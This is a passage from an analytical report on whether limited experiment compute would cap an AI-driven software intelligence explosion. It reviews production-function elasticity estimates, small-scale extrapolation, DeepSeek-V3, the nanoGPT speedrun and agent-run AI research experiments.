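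Accuracy can stay near zero while a model is steadily improving. Suppose an answer is correct only if all 20 of its tokens are right, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability is 80%, the model gets the whole answer right 1% of the time. At 90%, this rises to 12%, and at 95% to 36%. A researcher who measures only whole-answer accuracy would miss most of the early progress.

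Magnusson and colleagues got better forecasts from small models by measuring the probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of their accuracy. On two coding benchmarks, this raised how often the forecasts correctly picked the better of two datasets from little better than chance to about 80%. On five benchmarks, including these two, the method was right more than 80% of the time with only 0.01% of the target model's compute. However, small models remained almost useless for predicting accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy predicted better than probability when the smaller models were closer to the target model's size.

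OpenAI also used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to forecast how well GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems. But this forecast covered only one of the many kinds of problem a general-purpose model might be given. In the GPT-4.5 talk, one speaker said that test loss was predictable but called the resulting gains in intelligence "intangible".

Small differences in loss may not measurably affect capability. In Wen, Hall and colleagues' longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. This difference is too small to show that Muon was worse, but the results show no sign of a practical benefit from its lower loss.

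Post-training creates a larger gap between loss and capability. Ho's doubts about reasoning training in small models also apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. He accepts that researchers could think of both methods at small scale, but argues that they had to scale up to see whether the methods worked. Researchers can still test such methods in small models on narrow or easy tasks, as in the chess experiments, but those tests may not show how useful a general assistant or reasoning system will become.

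### What researchers can judge cheaply

Researchers can test some kinds of innovation without large experiments. They can work out memory savings with algebra, and they can find good scaling recipes and many training settings with careful small runs. They can also use small models to detect large gains that already appear at that scale, and to tell good datasets from clearly worse ones. The results are more reliable when researchers properly tune both of the methods they are comparing and test several model sizes.

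Small runs are much less reliable for measuring improvements of 10% or 20%, because noise or slightly wrong settings can hide a gain that small or make one appear where there is none. This is a serious limitation if most of the remaining improvements are that size. It is also hard to use small runs to judge ideas that do worse in small models and better only in models far larger than those tested, or methods that need a capable model to start from. Some engineering failures appear only when thousands of chips work together.

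Even then, researchers seldom need to test every idea at full scale. A company with 100 ideas might test each one with 1/10,000 of the compute of a frontier training run, the best 20 again with 1/100, and the best three with a tenth. Together, these tests would take about half the compute of one frontier run, while testing every idea at full scale would take as much as 100 frontier runs. These numbers are only illustrative, but a company could rely heavily on small experiments in this way and still need some very large ones.

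This kind of screening works only if the best ideas pass the small tests. Paino's remark concerns ideas that passed small tests and failed later. Hardly anyone measures how often small tests reject ideas that would have worked at large scale, because companies have little reason to run a large experiment on an idea that already lost in small ones. DataDecide measured this for datasets by training models of every size in the study on each of its 25 datasets, but there appears to be no comparable test for a broad set of new architectures or post-training methods.

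## Can research labour replace compute?

A company that cannot test every idea at full scale relies on its researchers to choose which ideas to test and to design small tests that predict full-scale results. Research labour can therefore save compute. If automated researchers could keep finding such savings, a fixed stock of chips would not hold them back for long, but if the savings run out, progress will slow however many researchers the chips can run. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, and much of the debate is about the value of its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

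### A production function with two inputs

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. Here the output, Y, is the pace of software progress. The inputs are research labour, L, which can be human or automated, and experiment compute, K. The usual form is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the start, when 1% more compute raises the pace by α%. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

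If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements and ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, the pace then approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ).

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through an example with equal weights and ρ = −0.2. In this example, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most (1/2)^(−5) = 32 times faster than it is today.

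The ceiling changes quickly with ρ. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour grows, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
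| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Output then has no ceiling as researchers are added, though each one adds less than the one before.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an intelligence explosion. But the value already matters at 1,000-fold growth, when progress is 32 times faster at ρ = 0 and only 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2.

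The ceiling also depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If a company minimises its costs, α equals compute's share of its research spending, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put at roughly two thirds for OpenAI in 2024. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 with equal weights, 7.6 if α is two thirds, and 243 if α is one third.

### Why a ceiling could end an explosion

Progress at 30 times today's pace would still be extraordinary. A ceiling threatens an explosion because new ideas become harder to find, so keeping up any given pace takes more and more research. Whitfill and Wu describe this with the equation

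rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and F is research effort, given by the production function above. The constant θ sets the overall speed, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The growth rate of A is the rate of improvement divided by A, or θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If φ is below 1, a given amount of effort therefore produces slower growth as algorithms improve.

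After full automation, better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, so labour grows along with A. If labour and compute are substitutes, effort keeps growing too, and an explosion occurs if φ + λ is above 1. Earlier studies found this possible, though the evidence was mixed. If they are complements, compute caps effort, and an explosion occurs only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a human research team of constant size would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

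The Cobb–Douglas case lies in between. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + (1 − α)λ > 1, which is harder to meet the more compute matters. So fixed compute can prevent an explosion even without a ceiling.

Sceptics often take σ from other industries. The Epoch post that Davidson answers uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to the post, an explosion would then end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson is unsure how that figure was derived, but on his assumptions progress could reach at most about six times today's pace.

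### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ from how companies changed their mix of inputs in response:

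ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

Here K is research compute and H is the number of employees. In this compute version, σ is estimated at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 by Monte Carlo simulation. Using the larger error, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 1.3 to 3.9.

Their alternative replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

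E = x × (research compute/training compute)

The factor x is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still be informative. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. A company whose research compute equals its training compute can then run 1,000 useful experiments. If both kinds of compute grow tenfold, it can still run only 1,000, because each experiment has to be ten times larger.

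In this frontier-experiment version, the estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 by simulation. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Adding two of the larger standard errors gives about 0.7, so even the top of the range implies that labour and experiments are complements.

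The versions give different results because they define the price of research differently. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages while compute took a growing share of research spending, which is what happens when inputs are substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If experiments take a growing share of spending even as they become more expensive, companies are not managing to replace them with labour.

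The choice between the two versions of the equation depends on whether innovation requires large experiments. Research compute is the right input if useful experiments can stay the same size as frontier models grow. If they must remain a constant fraction of the size of a frontier training run, the right input is the number of near-frontier experiments. Real research is probably a mixture of the two.

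### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and data. The brackets in the table contain the standard errors from simulation.

| Sample or method | σ, compute version | σ, frontier-experiment version |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
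| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every case, but this overstates how robust the compute version is. With different compute prices, that version's estimate falls below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements. Its estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out a value of 1 or less. The frontier-experiment version gives values near or below zero in every case.

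A more serious weakness is that the data contain no independent measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, based on a report of OpenAI's spending in 2024. That ratio conflicts with Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending that year. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio had changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiment result in particular "could be badly wrong", because they in effect assume that the number of experiments never changed.

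They also suggest a way to choose between the versions. If the compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change σ, but it changes σ greatly. This is weak evidence against the compute version, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation. Adding training compute could therefore change σ even if the compute version were right.

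### Estimates from other industries

Three of Davidson's seven replies to the compute objection concern the use of estimates from other industries. He notes that economists find ρ hard to measure, and that the ratio of labour to capital usually varies only about twofold in their data. An intelligence explosion would increase that ratio by several orders of magnitude.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they do not show that compute is less of a bottleneck than that figure implies. Whitfill and Wu's data come from AI companies, and one of their estimates is far more pessimistic than the manufacturing one. Extrapolation could also be too optimistic. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard research equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost instant progress. But some experiments have to finish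 before others can start.

Davidson also notes that economists find higher values of ρ over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around a newly abundant input. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. In an extreme example, he imagines unlimited AI researchers doing a neural network's calculations in their heads, so that labour replaces compute entirely, though he accepts that this would not work in practice. On fixed hardware, it would also use far more compute than running the experiment directly, because the AI researchers run on the same chips.

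Thinking faster does not shorten an experiment. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. They suggest that researchers could get around this by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but consider it unclear how far that could go.

### Cheaper experiments

Davidson also replies that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Labour and experiments would then both grow during an intelligence explosion, whereas the objection assumes that one of them is fixed.

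Under Whitfill and Wu's definition of a near-frontier experiment, more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of these experiments on the same compute, because the algorithms improve the frontier model as much as the experiments. For example, if a useful experiment needs 1% of the compute of a frontier run, doubling efficiency leaves the number of such experiments unchanged.

Davidson responds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though frontier-sized runs have become scarcer, a point Josephson called fair. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs the world could do falls by roughly a fifth to a third each year.

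But two other trends could have hidden a slowdown. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year for part of this time, and larger training runs made existing scale-dependent innovations more valuable. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which labour cannot compensate for limited compute at all, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if training runs stopped growing.

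Davidson's stronger point is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. This would raise x, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant in their analysis. Automated researchers who could learn as much from runs a tenth of the size could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. A single tenfold increase in x would also raise the ceiling without removing it, so extrapolation would have to keep improving.

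### Better researchers and the speed limit

Economic estimates of ρ mostly describe what happens when a company hires more workers of the same kind. Davidson argues that compute would limit smarter and faster researchers less, because they could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. If they were assuming constant compute, that is already slightly above the ceiling for ρ = −0.4.

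Eight guesses are weak evidence, and they are about differences between humans. Ho and Whitfill note that researchers have little data on how intelligence translates into research output. Very high returns to intelligence would strengthen Davidson's case. But if the goal is more intelligent models rather than more efficient ones, past progress may look much slower, which would make an explosion less likely.

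Davidson also estimates ρ from the largest speed-up that extra labour alone could produce. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they could manage less than thirtyfold. He bases these judgements on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as optimising every part of the training process. If labour and compute have equal weights, this rules out values of ρ below about −0.3 and makes values below −0.2 doubtful.

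He admits that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling. The inference also depends on α, the weight given to compute. If α is two thirds, a ceiling of ten corresponds to ρ = −0.18 instead of −0.3. Someone who shares his intuition about the maximum speed would then have to believe that labour replaces compute more easily than he supposes.

### Routes that need fewer experiments

Davidson gives most weight to the possibility that some ways of improving AI need little experiment compute. Researchers might extrapolate from small runs, build better tools around existing models, or use those models to generate better training data. An explosion needs only one such route to work, so the relevant value of ρ is the one for the most favourable route.

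Cunningham and colleagues give reasons why progress along a single route might soon stop. Some improvements have a natural limit. A kernel that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can be made at most twice as fast. Other improvements affect only one part of a larger process. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that take equal amounts of compute. Making one step ten times more efficient cuts the total by 45%, and even reducing its compute to zero cuts the total only by half.

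They call the resulting pattern a growth spurt. AI systems rapidly improve whatever is easy to test, and then progress slows because the remaining steps have become the bottleneck. An open-ended explosion could still come from something that affects all of AI development, such as better training data, but this pattern means that a fast start would be poor evidence of one.

In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Ho later put the chance of a similar event at around 15%, so their views are closer than their arguments suggest.

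### What a fivefold cut would do

The reader who objected to Josephson's account of the transformer also estimated how much algorithmic progress would slow if a company lost four fifths of its compute. With the same human researchers, progress would be about half as fast. If AI systems did all the research, it would be about 3.5 times slower, because the company could run fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments.

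The estimate for human-led research uses a Cobb–Douglas function in which progress rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.43, so a fivefold change in compute changes progress by a factor of about 2 (5^0.43). For automated research, the reader adds 0.32 to the exponent to account for the lost labour, which gives 5^0.75, or about 3.3. The reader rounds this up because experiments might matter more once labour is abundant. The exponents come from a survey of expert guesses rather than measurements.

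People who agree closely about the effect of moderate changes in compute can still disagree completely about an explosion. With equal weights and a constant human workforce, a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 2.2 at ρ = 0, 2.4 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.0 at ρ = −1. Yet unlimited labour could speed up progress without limit at ρ = 0, but by at most a factor of 2 at ρ = −1.

### What the returns to research leave out

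Forecasts of an explosion usually depend on the return to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research and nothing else is scarce, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r in 2025 were between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

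But Ho and Whitfill do not think such estimates can settle the question. One of their measures of research effort counts papers about language, which misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, an important part of the transformer that came largely from computer vision. Their other measure uses OpenAI's staff and compute, which leaves out academic research. Including academia would probably make measured research effort grow more slowly and so raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, not a year-by-year record.

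They also show how scarce compute lowers the return to research labour. In the Cobb–Douglas case (ρ = 0) with a weight of two thirds on compute, only a third of the return applies to labour. This lowers the range of returns from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson's original report with Eth also assumed ρ = 0 but still found returns high enough for an explosion. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much weight to give compute, and would remain even if everyone agreed on ρ.

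The estimates may also attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort, a flaw that Ho later pointed out in the usual models. If so, r on fixed hardware could be even lower.

### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how useful each improvement in AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress accelerates if the product of three quantities is above 1:

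- the return to research, r
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of software efficiency

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They take the last quantity, about 6.5, from the relation between ECI scores and training compute. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

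For comparison, Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so if AI provided no benefit at the start, each point corresponds to a 9% increase in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the benefit per point to rise.

If compute does not grow, a fourfold increase in labour productivity raises the pace of research by less than fourfold. In a Cobb–Douglas model with equal weights on labour and compute, the pace doubles, which is a gain of about 4% per ECI point. With a weight of two thirds on compute, the gain is about 3% per point.

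The threshold depends on the assumed rate of software progress. Only that rate varies in the table, and research inputs grow threefold a year throughout.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Required rise in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | over 40% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier, initial training) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 1.00 | 15% |
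| 10-fold (Ho's guess for all training) | 2.10 | 7% |

Ho's faster rate lowers the threshold below the 9% estimate. But if much of that progress depended on growing training runs, the relevant rate on fixed hardware is lower, which raises the threshold again. Scale dependence also makes the figure of 6.5 less reliable, because better algorithms and extra compute would no longer affect capability in the same way. The calculation is useful for organising new data, but it cannot yet show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

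*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways in which AI speeds up research. Better capability lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks, while better efficiency lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already perform. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Without capability gains, the tasks left to humans hold back progress. Automating more tasks without improving efficiency only spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more of them.

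For each condition, he compares progress with the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency on a fixed task improves about 2.5-fold a year, a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The return for capability is 3.45. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs, but he says this share should not be read as a probability.

His model assumes σ = 0.61 for the elasticity between different research tasks, not between labour and experiments. In his model, compute is used only to run automated researchers, and he explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. So an explosion is uncertain even without the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The elasticity between tasks accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty in his results, but this does not mean that the trade-off between labour and experiments is unimportant.

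Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude from limited data that an intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether this is necessary.

### Experiments that could measure the trade-off

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. Random assignment would avoid a major problem with company data, which is that compute, staff, wages and model size all change together. They also want more tests of whether methods from small training runs keep working in large ones, but few organisations have the budget to test this at frontier scale.

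Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, using AI instead of human labour to reduce the cost. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute are complements, doubling both should increase progress by more than the product of the two separate effects.

Such a survey could detect only a severe bottleneck. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, doubling either input alone raises the pace of progress by a factor of 1.40. Multiplying the two separate effects gives 1.95, while doubling both inputs together gives 2, and no manager could estimate progress precisely enough to notice the difference. At ρ = −1, the product is 1.78, which would still be hard to distinguish from 2.

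Larger changes in labour would be far more informative about ρ. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase at constant compute makes progress 10 times faster at ρ = 0, 6 times faster at ρ = −0.2, 3.9 times faster at ρ = −0.4 and twice as fast at ρ = −1. A company could not hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping its budget for experiments fixed. It would have to repeat the trial with larger target models to learn whether experiments need to grow as frontier models do. The results would apply only to the kind of agents it used, and Cunningham and colleagues report that current agents' gains level off early on one optimisation task.

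## What progress on fixed hardware has looked like

No leading AI company has stopped adding chips and then measured how fast its software kept improving. The available substitutes for such a test are a reconstruction of past progress, a company that had fewer chips than its rivals, and AI agents that worked within set budgets. In each, some uses of compute stayed constant while others varied.

### The same innovations at constant compute

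Forethought estimates that innovations from 2017 to 2025 raised efficiency 21,400-fold as frontier training compute grew, but would have raised it only 155-fold in runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. A 155-fold gain is equivalent to doubling every 13 months, but that average combines one large jump, the switch to transformers, with years of little change. The other gains that Gundlach and colleagues count at this scale, from newer components and mixtures of experts, total only about 2.7-fold. Those gains alone would have doubled efficiency only once every five or six years.

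But the reconstruction leaves out better training text, which gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 in the small runs that compared old and new datasets. With that gain included, the total without the transformer is about 32-fold, or a doubling roughly every 19 months. The two sources measure performance differently, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that progress at fixed compute looks nearly flat mainly when data is ignored.

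The comparison also holds constant only the size of the training run. It takes the innovations as given, but researchers found them while their budgets for experiments were growing. With fewer experiments, they might have found fewer innovations, or ones better suited to small runs.

Forethought thinks the comparison could make fast progress on fixed hardware seem either less or more likely. On the pessimistic reading, past progress at constant compute was slower than the usual estimates, so future progress at constant compute will probably be slower too.

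On the optimistic reading, some algorithms may be useful only in training runs above a certain size. If runs reached 10³² FLOP before compute stopped growing, automated researchers might find many methods that had no value at 10²⁷ FLOP. Larger experiments would also make these methods easier to recognise, because a gain that grows with scale is less likely to be confused with the effect of a well-tuned baseline.

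Forethought's supporting examples are that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, and that organising 10,000 people well probably brings larger gains than organising ten. Both concern what large systems can do, so they are weak evidence about undiscovered training methods. The optimistic reading is also most plausible just after compute has grown rapidly, when few people have worked at the new scale. If compute then stayed constant for years, researchers would gradually use up the best ideas.

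### DeepSeek-V3

US export controls on advanced chips created a rough natural experiment. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 2,000 chips running for two months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and, according to Sanderson and colleagues, performed about as well as V3 or worse. They treat the 11-fold reduction in chip-hours as a rough compute-equivalent gain but warn that several other differences affect the figure.

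Chip-hours are a poor measure of training compute. DeepSeek's chips had slower connections than those used for Llama 3.1, but the company did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These differences seem to have roughly cancelled out. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times as much.

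Even so, the ratio doesn't measure how much DeepSeek discovered with few chips. The two companies used different training text, which could explain part of the result. Meta also chose a dense model rather than a mixture of experts. Ant Group's formula implies that a mixture of experts using about 3% of its experts would be about 13 times as compute-efficient as a dense model at DeepSeek-V3's compute, if the formula holds that far beyond the runs it is based on. This one design choice could account for the whole difference, and DeepSeek could build on years of published work by others on mixtures of experts.

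The 2.788 million hours also leave out earlier experiments. Barnett's compute estimates for the papers that introduced DeepSeek's version of mixtures of experts and its multi-head latent attention total 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twelfth of the final run. He considers his totals lower bounds. At two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 12% to 23% of spending on research and development compute. If DeepSeek was similar, its total compute was between four and eight times that of its final run.

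Sanderson and colleagues mention doubts about DeepSeek's figures and quote its chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. Josephson classifies the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 as compute-dependent, so he sees the model as evidence that large-scale compute and algorithms work together. The case shows that a company with restricted access to chips could get close to the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about a world with fixed hardware, because DeepSeek's stock of chips could grow and it could learn from companies with far more compute.

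### A contest on one machine

The nanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, comes closer to fixed hardware because every contestant uses a machine with eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup that works out to a doubling in speed about every four and a half months.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for a factor of 3.0, and ideas the contestants invented for a factor of 1.6. Early records came mostly from changes to the architecture, while later ones relied more on optimisers and kernels.

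The contest therefore shows that a group with fixed hardware can use many ideas. It is weaker evidence of how many such a group could produce alone, since the ideas contestants invented themselves gave only about a 1.3-fold speedup a year. Other people had found the imported ideas, sometimes with much more compute. Part of the total speedup also came from starting with old and inefficient code, which left easy improvements that a frontier company would already have made.

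AI agents have since joined the contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on the track that counts training steps. The agents could change only the optimiser, schedules, initialisation and some other settings. They made about 10,000 runs and reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

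The search took about 14,000 hours on H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would have performed around 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 200 times the compute Shazeer used for all 14 models in his 2019 test of multi-query attention. The agents replaced human labour here, but they ran many experiments to find a small improvement.

A larger test, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 runs with 18 AI models. Each run had eight H200s and could last about eight days. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the claimed human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, 17% below the starting point. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows that this run reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so it made about half of its improvement in the first day and took the following week to make the rest.

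Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 2,930 steps in the same test, almost level with Claude Opus 5 at 2,920. Developers subject to US export controls can therefore still build models that do well at this kind of research. The ranking doesn't list either model's training compute, so the result doesn't show how large a compute shortage Moonshot overcame.

According to Prime Intellect, the leading agents mostly applied known optimiser techniques instead of inventing new ones. They worked on a model with 124 million parameters, and the results do not include tests of the improvements on larger models. METR had also called the agents' earlier contributions to the speedrun relatively shallow.

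One small project did test its changes on a larger model. Fortune (March 2026) reported that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had let an agent run about 700 experiments over two days on code for training a small language model. The agent found about 20 improvements, which together made training 11% faster on a larger but still small model.

Schmid describes several of the changes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. The agent added a missing scaling factor in the attention layers, widened an attention window and corrected settings for the AdamW optimiser. All of the improvements still worked when the model went from 12 layers to 24. However, these were corrections to Karpathy's code, and another developer might already have got these details right. Doubling the depth is also a very small step towards frontier scale.

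Agents might contribute more by making it practical to try unusual ideas. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, a review of a contest to train very small models, reports that coding agents made speculative approaches much easier to prototype. Half of the entries on the experimental leaderboard beat a simple baseline, and some alternatives to the transformer performed well. Nobody appears to have tested these ideas at frontier scale since.

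### Faster code and kernels

The largest published speedup by an automated researcher comes from a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

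This is an engineering speedup. The correctness checks reward faster code for a fixed task, and Prime Intellect notes that the test runs on an ordinary processor, without AI chips. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Because all the models started from the same code, comparing them still shows that AI became far better at this part of the work within a year, but not that frontier training became 52 times cheaper.

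METR (2026) raises a similar concern about benchmarks for AI research in general. Agents may find good solutions to textbook or toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier.

Google has tested AI-designed code in its own production systems. Its AlphaEvolve system uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and bases further proposals on the best ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made an important kernel for the Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

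These two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster and found a scheduling rule that lets Google recover 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. All of these are engineering gains reported by Google itself, and the kernel and scheduling results concern systems at full scale.

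AlphaEvolve has also found new mathematical methods, including one that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for this case. A program can check such a result exactly without training a model, so researchers do not have to extrapolate from small runs. Google does not report a saving in AI training from this method.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists wider uses. The system took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a task that had taken people months. The payment company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improve the model's quality. Neither Google nor Klarna has published enough detail to tell whether the gain came from a new method or from fixing inefficient code. Google also used AlphaEvolve to design circuits for its next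 AI chips, but new chips would not help a company that had to keep its existing hardware.

### Agents on open research questions

Research also involves deciding what is worth studying, which making code faster does not require. Anthropic tested this broader ability on the safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model's performance was the floor for the results, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers was the ceiling.

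Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week. Claude-based agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, but the agents designed all the experiments, so their gain came from new experimental methods as well as faster code. However, Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

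Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder test by removing the fixed score. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments on AI chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

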